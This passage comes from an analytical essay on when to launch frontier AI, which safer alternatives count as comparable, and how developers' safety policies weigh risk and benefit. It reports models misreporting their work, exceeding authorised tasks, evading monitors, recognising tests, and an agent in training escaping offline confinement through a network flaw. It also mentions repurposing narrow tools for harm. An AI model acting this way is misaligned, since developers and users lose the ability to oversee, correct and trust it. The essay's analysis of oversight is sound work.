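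A supporter of an early launch could answer that waiting is also imposed on people without their consent, including a dying man who would gladly take the risk. McMahan's suggestion that benefits need only match the harms when the same people receive both also supports this side, because everyone alive would share the risk. But they would not share it equally, since a healthy young person could lose many decades of life and a dying man almost nothing. A launch also cannot be undone, so waiting keeps both options open. These are strong reasons to seek broad agreement first, even if they do not show that a majority is the right threshold.

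### People who do not yet exist

Leaving out future generations makes an enormous difference, as Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed. It estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. With ten billion people per star and ten trillion stars, each second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed.

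Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of millions of years would waste only a small part of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste everything. He calculated that someone who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live should accept a delay of more than ten million years (one per cent of a billion) to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

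The 2026 paper does not contradict this. Bostrom already said in 2003 that someone who cares only about particular people, and not about creating more of them, should put more emphasis on speed so that people now alive survive to enjoy the benefits. The new paper works out that side of the argument in detail. Häggström thinks publishing that side first was irresponsible, and calls the stated limit a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the recommendations. Bostrom does put the limit in his subtitle, and he says the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. But he also offers a practical slogan that a hurried reader could easily mistake for his overall advice.

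Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who may never exist. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* explains that declining to create a happy person seems to leave nobody worse off. But a future life could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make our lives valuable.

Someone can think the timing model's wait is too short without settling this. In the earlier example, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by about 11% and cut the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Anyone who thought humanity's survival was worth that sacrifice would prefer the longer wait.

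Even people who care only about humanity's survival would not wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if it waits about 38 years, until the risk from AI is around 1%. Binder used this kind of model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

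### Pauses that go wrong

All these models assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a real pause might be much worse than the one in the calculation. It could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. It could stop careful companies while less scrupulous ones continue, or exempt the armed forces, which would move the work into secret military projects. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. A government might also need oppressive powers to enforce the pause.

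A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom suggests this might happen if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would then have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

In the earlier figures, a launch after 9.4 years yields an average of 910 years of life, an immediate launch 700, and a permanent ban 40. If the only danger in attempting the pause were a permanent ban, the attempt would be better than launching at once as long as the chance of a ban was below about 24%. With a starting risk of 20% instead of 50%, the best delay is only eight months and gains so little that even a small chance of a ban would outweigh the gain.

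Many of the failures Bostrom lists are reasons to pause in a better way. In his model, a short pause near the end of development would achieve more than a long one now. It would also give people less time to evade it. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts that lead at a few months at most, and in many of his scenarios the recommended pause is longer, so the developer could complete it only if its rivals waited too.

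## What counts as a comparable alternative to a frontier AI model

If a developer waits, people get much the same AI system later. A developer can also reduce risk by offering a different system, such as a specialised tool or a weaker model. Whether that system counts as a good enough replacement often depends on how the developer describes the benefit.

### Describing the benefit

Suppose a company defends a general-purpose model by saying it will help find new drugs. A program that only predicts which molecules kill bacteria also helps find drugs, so the company has to consider it as an alternative. If the company instead says its model can do any intellectual work, the program no longer qualifies, and almost nothing but another frontier model could.

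Whether an alternative counts as comparable can depend on how the benefit is described. In an invented example, a general model brings 100 units of benefit: 20 from drug discovery, 40 from programming, 30 from office work and tutoring, and 10 from everything else. A specialised tool brings 18 units, all from drug discovery. It keeps 90% of the benefit if the benefit is described as "helping to find drugs", but only 18% if it is described as "doing any intellectual work". If a comparable alternative must keep at least 80%, the tool qualifies only under the first description.

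Advertising tends to describe a product in terms that no other product could meet. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the company's flagship "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Only one model can be the most intelligent, so if that were the benefit to be matched, no other model could be an alternative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, is more specific. It recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol, a cheaper model, for "everyday work". By that description, Sol could replace Astra for only some customers.

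Requiring the same description in both tests is one way to stop a developer from choosing whichever description suits it. If the developer counts medical cures as the benefit that justifies the risk, a safer system that finds cures is an alternative, even if it can't write contracts. If the developer counts all intellectual work, it may reject that system as an alternative, but it then has to show that the other work is worth the risk too. In the example, drug discovery supplies only 20 of the 100 units of benefit, so cures alone could not justify a model that did 40 units of harm.

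The alternative can also be a group of systems. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many services, each built for a particular task, could together provide very general abilities. Suppose the drug tool provides 18 units, an older programming model 34, and a modest office assistant 28, for a total of 80. A frontier model's advantage over them would mostly be in work that crosses fields, such as reading a chemistry paper and then writing software to test its claims.

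### Specialised systems

Specialised AI has already done important scientific work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a model on about 2,300 molecules to recognise those that stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. When they applied it to about 6,000 existing compounds, it picked out halicin, previously studied as a diabetes treatment, which then worked against two dangerous infections in mice.

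Neither system could break into a hospital's computers or copy itself out of a laboratory. This is clear without a safety test, because the systems can only make predictions about molecules. That limit removes most of the risk that they will pursue goals of their own, and it makes them useless to fraudsters and hackers.

A narrow system can still be misused within its own field. Urbina and colleagues report in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that they changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one, but a narrow tool for a dangerous subject may still need its own restrictions.

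Specialised tools work best when a problem has a fixed form, plenty of data and a quick way to check the answers. Much of drug development doesn't fit this description, because scientists also have to read the literature, decide which experiments to run and work out why some fail. General models may help more with these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on a test in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. A good score on such a test is weaker evidence of benefit than a drug that works in mice, but the test covers work that AlphaFold doesn't do.

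### Systems that answer but do not act

An AI *agent* pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running programs, sending messages and using websites. Agents broke into Hugging Face. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts instead of acting.

It would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories that could explain the available data. An *inference machine* would then answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories with better support. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. A theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a 10% chance, and a rival theory with a weight of 0.3 gives 80%. The answer would be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80%, or 31%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 10%, and researchers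 relying on it might take a dangerous drug to trial.

A Scientist AI keeps much of the benefit for science, since researchers could use it to compare theories and choose informative experiments. However, it would not carry out the work itself. It might predict that a change to a program will fix a fault, but a person would have to make the change and run the program. Customers who buy agents to save that labour would not consider it a substitute.

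It aims mainly to remove the risk that the AI will acquire goals and act on them. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a correct answer about how to make a virus more dangerous helps a criminal whether or not the AI has goals.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This could help developers, who currently try to catch misbehaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working on a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. A guardrail that judged the action itself would not depend on the agent revealing its plans, but it would have to foresee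 consequences about as well as the agent does.

The evidence for this alternative is mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper describes a design and gives reasons to expect it to be safe, but it doesn't present a working system that rivals frontier models. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, the same year to develop the idea. Until someone shows that a Scientist AI can do valuable research, a developer can't say how much of a frontier model's benefit it would keep.

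### Withholding the dangerous abilities

A developer can instead offer a general model and restrict what people do with it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. OpenAI warned that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still released it in September 2026, with extra protections. OpenAI trained the model to resist users who try to trick it into giving forbidden help, and to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The company also monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI gave access first to a limited set of organisations, and to paying ChatGPT users within days.

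This approach keeps most of the benefit, because few people who use a model for ordinary work, such as spreadsheets, also want help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Security engineers who repair software flaws are the most likely to lose out. A developer can vet them and give them more access, but some small organisations will not pass.

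The restrictions remove less risk than they seem to, because the model still has the ability. Someone who stole the weights could train away the refusals, so OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its development systems more strictly. An AI without the ability would have less need for these precautions.

Outsiders can also copy some of the ability without stealing anything, by training another model on the original's outputs, which is called *distillation*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model could learn dangerous skills this way without the original's safeguards. The company considers a model's hidden reasoning especially valuable to copiers. In its own tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.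 That is a large improvement against one method, but copiers can still train on the ordinary answers every customer sees.

A more thorough approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models showed no noticeable loss of other abilities, and they resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and much larger models might infer some of it.

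Hacking skills are harder to keep out of a model than dangerous biology, because they overlap with ordinary programming skills. OpenAI notes that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn things that are also useful for attacks. A developer may be able to remove dangerous biology from a model without losing much else, but may have to rely on refusals and monitoring against computer attacks.

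### A less capable model

A weaker model is the easiest alternative to find, because the developer usually sells one already. It can be a close substitute. On one programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about one-fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Newsroom America.

The two models also pose similar risks. OpenAI rates both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to the system card (the safety report released with a model) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. A customer who switches from Astra to Sol gives up little, but by these ratings removes only one kind of risk.

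An older model would have weaker hacking abilities, but it may behave worse. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, its monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both findings could be right, because a newer model may break rules less often in general but be better at completing an attack when it does break them.

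Ranking models by safety requires knowing both how often they fail and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a weaker model oversteps its instructions in 4% of tasks, doing 1 unit of harm each time, while a stronger one does so in 2% of tasks, doing 5 units of harm each time. The weaker model fails twice as often but does less harm on average, 0.04 units per task compared with 0.10. If the stronger model's failures did only 1.5 units of harm each, it would average 0.03 units per task and be the safer model.

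### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved one model and released another within about a day, which makes a useful test of these ideas. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

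The next day the company released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for one-fifth of the price. GPT-6 Astra was a model customers could already use, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI replaced a risky model with a safer one that was almost as good. OpenAI may also have planned Sol's release long in advance. Whatever its reasons, the case is useful for working out what a comparison between a risky model and a safer alternative would require.

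Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* collects some of the company's figures:

| Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test (DeepSWE) | Equal to Astra | Equal to Sol |
| Computer-use test (OSWorld 2.0, offline) | 2.1 points behind | 2.1 points ahead |
| Cost per task on a science test | $5.47 | $23.80 |
| Failures in a computer-use safety test | 4.3% | 2.4% |
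| Attempts to get round a warning | 23.5% | 17.4% |

On the last two measures, Sol is much safer than the previous Sol, which scored 17.4% and 64.4%, but somewhat less safe than GPT-6 Astra. Sol is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but on these figures it is not a safer substitute unless its failures do less damage.

To decide whether Sol was a comparable alternative to GPT-6.1 Astra, we would need to know what GPT-6.1 Astra could have added. GPT-6 Astra stayed available, so customers lost only the improvement between the two versions. If GPT-6 Astra were worth 100 units to them and GPT-6.1 Astra 106, customers would have lost 6 units of value when the new model was shelved. The alternative to releasing it would then be to keep GPT-6 Astra, with Sol as a cheaper addition.

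Mint reports one such improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. The company had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. Which model is the better product again depends on how the benefit is described. A model that stops to ask permission is worse if customers want difficult jobs finished without being bothered. But if they want the model to finish the jobs they authorised, asking is part of what they pay for, and GPT-6.1 Astra was the worse product in that respect.

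Similar average test scores would not be enough to show that two models bring similar benefits. Suppose Astra completes 700 of 1,000 tasks, and Sol completes 679 of those 700 and no others, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If all the tasks are equally valuable, a customer who switches to Sol loses 3% of the benefit. If the 21 tasks that only Astra can do are each worth 50 ordinary ones, the customer loses about 61%. A fair comparison would therefore look separately at the hardest valuable tasks. It would use work that customers need, preferably chosen by someone other than the developer.

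The comparison would also account for price. Sol costs one-fifth as much as Astra, so a customer could have it try a difficult problem several times and keep the best answer, which may close the gap where answers are easy to check. Lower prices also encourage more use. Failure rates are probably higher in the safety test than in ordinary work, but if they were the same, Astra would fail 24 times in 1,000 tasks and Sol 43 times. If people gave Sol three times as many tasks because it was cheaper, it would fail 129 times. The extra work would have benefits too, but people other than the customer may bear the extra risk.

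Finally, both models would have to be given the same safety tests under the same conditions, with the results broken down by the severity of failures. The published figures for Sol are weak evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved because of its faults.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier update, GPT-6.1 Astra, to establish stronger safeguards. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for an update, but got a better one. By OpenAI's account in Newsroom America, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. If it is also much safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay was a small sacrifice.

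It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safer. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes compares it with GPT-6 Astra and reports similar behaviour in most alignment tests. But the new model is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, which resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It also showed more signs of recognising when researchers were testing it, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Measuring what the extra weeks achieved would require a direct comparison between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

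### Benefits of different kinds

A medical tool may save a few lives, while a general model saves an hour a week for millions of users. People don't agree on how many saved hours are worth one life, so they may never agree on which system does more good.

Developers can sometimes avoid the conversion by giving different systems to different people. Suppose a million customers use a frontier model, and 950,000 of them do work that a weaker, safer model handles just as well. The developer could give everyone the weaker model and let the 50,000 who need more apply for the frontier model. That would keep nearly all the benefits of every kind while giving only a twentieth as many people access to the frontier model. The risk might not fall by the same proportion, because criminals would try to get access too.

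This works for deployment but not for training, because the developer has to build the frontier model, which creates risks of theft and internal misuse, even if only 50,000 people will use it. At the training stage, someone has to judge whether the benefit to those 50,000 is worth the risk to everyone else. If they are mostly scientists working on deadly diseases, it may be. It is harder to argue that slightly better slide presentations justify building a model that could attack well-protected computers.

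### Alternatives that exist only on paper

No real AI model would pass a comparison with imagined systems, because critics can always imagine one with all the benefits and none of the dangers. But if only finished products counted as alternatives, a developer that never worked on safer designs could keep saying that none existed.

A comparable alternative is best defined as one that would be available for the particular decision. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model can't offer a Scientist AI instead, but it can choose to help build one when it sets its research budget for the next three years. Suppose the research would cost 2 units and had a 10% chance of leading to a system that made later decisions 50 units better. The expected gain would be 5 units, so the research would be worth funding, even though nobody should rely on its success.

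Before treating a safer system as available for an immediate decision, a developer would want evidence that it works on the tasks in question and that someone can supply enough of it in time. AlphaFold meets these conditions for predicting protein shapes, and older language models meet them for much office work. An agreement among developers to hold back is harder to classify, because no company can make one alone.

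### Risks too uncertain to rank

The meaning of the safety figures for Sol and GPT-6 Astra depends on how many tests each model took. With 200 tests each, failure rates of 4.3% and 2.4% would mean about nine and five failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 tests each, they would mean 86 and 48 failures, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing is much less useful for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, researchers would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. This figure holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises tests may behave differently when tested, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

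When test results are too weak to rank two options, differences in their design may be a more reliable guide. We can be confident that AlphaFold is less likely than an AI agent to send threatening emails, because it can't send email. Similarly, Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cut off its most capable systems' internet access before it resumed training them, and OpenAI could expect this to reduce misuse.

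Design can fail too. The OpenAI agent that caused the pause in training was supposed to work offline, but it exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A capable agent can search for gaps in its confinement, which a program that only predicts protein shapes cannot do, so developers can rely more on a system's lack of an ability than on barriers meant to contain that ability.

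Some pairs of options will remain impossible to rank, such as a new model that rarely misbehaves but is hard to monitor and an older one that misbehaves more often but in ways that are easy to see. When the benefits are similar, a developer has good reason to prefer the option it can withdraw if its choice turns out to be wrong. This favours running a model on the developer's own computers over publishing its weights, and a small trial over a worldwide release.

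### Safe systems that someone could make risky

Urbina and colleagues turned a drug-design program into a poison-design program by changing what it rewarded. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. They would ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, tell the system the result and ask again. A user can combine many copies of a weak model, and a rival can copy a restricted model's skills through distillation.

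This possibility reduces the advantage of a safer option but often doesn't remove it. In the earlier four-option example, restricted release brings 95 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will defeat the restrictions and raise the harm to 40, the same as with full release. The expected harm of restricted release is then 16, which leaves a net benefit of 79, compared with 60 for full release. Restricted release has the higher net benefit unless the chance of failure is above about 83%.

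Developers should therefore include the difficulty of the conversion in the comparison, instead of simply calling a system safe or unsafe. They should also consider who could do it and whether they would notice. If converting a question-answering system took a large team and expensive computers, petty criminals could not manage it, though a hostile government might. A company that runs the system on its own computers can look for someone who asks thousands of linked questions about what to do next and cut off their access, but if it has published the weights, it will probably never know that someone has converted the system.

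## What AI developers' policies require

Whether a developer must make comparisons like these depends largely on its own policies. Anthropic published the first company policy on catastrophic risks from frontier models in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

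Many of these policies began with a limit on risk, which differs from both tests. In the four-option example, a limit of 20 units of harm rules out full release, which does 40, however large its benefits are. A limit of 50 permits full release, even though restricted release would do nearly as much good with a quarter of the harm. A developer that stays within its limit doesn't have to consider whether a safer option would achieve the same thing.

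### Limits on risk

A *risk threshold* limits risk directly, for instance to a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Few people trust estimates of AI risk enough to apply such a figure, so companies mostly rely on *capability thresholds*, which describe something dangerous that a model might be able to do and the safeguards it would then need. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

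In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". For example, a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals. According to GovAI, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

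Anthropic considered benefits when it chose these safeguards, but once it had chosen them, a model's benefits could not make up for a missing safeguard. If two models could help to make the same weapon, they needed the same protection against theft, even if one might cure cancer and the other wrote advertisements.

### The risk-benefit determination

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy, and by July it had reached version 3.4. In that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company aims to ensure that the benefits of its models to the world exceed their costs. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the company believes the benefits justify the identified risks and, if so, why.

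This is a net-benefit test. Anthropic still recommends limits on catastrophic risk for the whole industry and expects to stay within them in several areas, but it no longer promises to stay within them regardless of what its competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

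The new duty mainly requires the company to give an explanation, and Version 3.4 does not specify what happens if the benefits fall short. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report and decide how it affects the company's plans. In some cases, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

The timing also limits what the determination can change. A Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already released and the riskiest ones it uses internally, but Anthropic can deploy a new model before the next report. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, and within 30 days of recognising the danger when a risky model is used internally. The public may therefore learn how the company justified a model months after the risks of theft and internal misuse began.

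### Adding safeguards or choosing another project

Nothing in version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show that no safer option would bring similar benefits. The policy requires many safeguards that make a chosen project safer, but they don't require the company to consider whether it should have chosen a different one. These safeguards include programs that screen conversations for help with weapons, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights.

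Suppose a developer plans a general model that will be very good at hacking. A duty to add safeguards may lead the developer to check users' identities and watch for attacks. A further duty to consider other projects would require it to compare the model with a tool for chemists, a model trained on different data, or the same model a year later. British safety law resembles the first duty, and REACH, the EU's chemicals law, resembles the second.

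The line between the two duties is not sharp. Restricted release is a safeguard if we define the project as the model, but a different project if we define it as the product. But a company that only has to add safeguards will usually start with the model it wants and then look for safeguards to add.

A few clauses in Anthropic's policy come closer to the alternatives test. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. The court in the tugboat case required more, because its standard did not depend on competitors acting first.

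If Anthropic justifies a high level of risk by citing the risks its competitors pose, its policy also requires it to discuss the benefits, if any, of maintaining its existing models or of advancing the frontier. That discussion could show that the existing models already provide most of the benefit, but the policy does not say that Anthropic must then go no further than those models. Outside reviewers, when there are any, must also recommend ways to reduce risk further. They could recommend a different project, but Anthropic would not have to follow the recommendation.

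### The determination of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It rated the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research as "very low". The rating was "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by Anthropic's models and for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It was "low", with substantial uncertainty, for help with new types of these weapons.

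The determination itself takes two sentences. Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. The report describes three kinds of benefit:

- Anthropic can put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It gives charities discounts of 70–75% on some products, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
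- It can develop safety practices, make them cheaper and persuade other companies to adopt them.
- It can inform the public and governments about what advanced AI can do, with the credibility of a company that builds it.

Anthropic counted only the benefits it brings beyond those of the industry as a whole. This restriction is sensible because, if a scientist could make the same discovery with another company's model, Anthropic cannot claim the whole discovery as a benefit of its own work.

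Anthropic also acknowledged that it may speed up the whole industry. Competitors can copy its models, learn from its methods and attract investors by pointing to its success. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also reduce some risks, for example by helping democracies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anthropic found it unclear whether acceleration does more good than harm, and called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding of low risk. It still concluded that it passed the test, without estimating how large the benefits or this possible harm would be.

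The main alternative in the report is for Anthropic to stop being a frontier company. Anthropic does not want to keep its position "at all costs" and accepts that there are many other ways to do good, but it does not compare them with its own plan. It argues that leaving the frontier would lose an opportunity that was hard to win and would be hard to replicate.

There are options between staying at the frontier and leaving it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying brings 100 units of benefit and 30 of harm, while keeping one generation behind the leaders brings 85 of benefit and 10 of harm. Staying at the frontier passes easily when compared with stopping altogether, which brings neither. Compared with keeping one generation behind, it adds 15 units of benefit and 20 of harm, so it fails the trade-off version of the alternatives test. Real numbers might favour the frontier, but Anthropic's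 determination does not include this comparison.

Some of the benefits do not need the most capable model. Charities and many scientists can use a discounted older one. Anthropic has a better case that its safety work needs the most capable model. It argues that a company can learn how to make safety practices affordable only by trying them while competing at the frontier, and that otherwise it "would simply be theorizing". Tests of new dangerous abilities also require a model that has them. But a company could do that research on a model it never sold, or sold only to some customers, so even this benefit does not settle what it should release.

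The determination also covers the company's work as a whole, so one harmful model could pass if the company's other activities were valuable enough to outweigh its harm.

### The August report and Model 2

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company again concluded that it passed its "societal cost-benefit test", as quoted by Webull, a share-trading platform that carries financial news.

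Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists the benefits Anthropic claimed this time, including its support for some AI safety laws, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its published research, and its cautious handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release. He finds some merit in several of these claims but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about them. He thinks the answer depends heavily on how the company behaves in future, since it sought to reach the frontier so that it could act well later.

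Anthropic offered Mythos to certain customers instead of everyone, which the alternatives test might have required. It then counted this choice among the benefits of being a frontier company. Under a rule that required the safer option, the company would have had to restrict the model anyway.

The report also disclosed mistakes. Over eleven months, the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use and came from roughly 50,000 people. There is no sign that anyone used it to make a weapon. But leaving the filters off seems to have served no purpose, so the risk was avoidable, even though the company's work as a whole could still pass a net-benefit test.

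A word like "low" can cover a wide range of risk, as some of the report's estimates show. For new biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5–20% per decade. With ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he reports. If the attack would kill 20 million people and AI models raised its probability by a tenth, the models would cause between 100 and 40,000 expected deaths per decade. We cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh a harm that uncertain if they are only listed, with no indication of their size.

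The August report describes two models that Anthropic uses only internally. The stronger one, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Axios reports that the company does not plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead.

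Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been too dangerous to release, too helpful to competitors, or simply built for internal work. Keeping it internal therefore does not establish that Anthropic compared release with a safer option and chose the safer one. A company that keeps a specialised research tool to itself has not necessarily given up anything for safety.

Keeping Model 2 internal does not remove its risks. Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad, and criticises Anthropic for relying on protections that are not designed to stop hostile governments. Under an alternatives test, the company would also have to compare using Model 2 internally with using Mythos 5 for the same research. Model 2's higher score suggests that it would save the company's researchers work, but faster AI research is one of the dangers the Risk Reports cover.

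### What outside reviewers found

The determination is only as reliable as the risk estimates behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of the February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, partly because the argument had serious problems with rigour. This means Anthropic had not shown the risk to be as low as the cost-benefit determination assumed, though the risk was not necessarily high.

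The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and wants it to request one next time. Otherwise, version 3.4 requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic extent and omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can also judge only the options that Anthropic presents or that they think of themselves, and the policy does not require Anthropic to list any.

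### Other developers and the EU code

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 rely mainly on limits. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A "Critical" model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. Companies revise such documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

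Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta first identifies catastrophes it wants to prevent, then assesses how much a model would contribute to them. It would not release a model it rated high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. Meta also considers a model's benefits, partly to avoid destroying them with safeguards.

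These frameworks can lead a company to delay, restrict or abandon a model, but they do not require the company to show that a different project could not have provided similar benefits. Safety cases do not require this either. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases during training is valuable because it applies before the model is finished, but a company could prove that a training run was acceptably safe without asking whether a smaller or more specialised model would have been enough.

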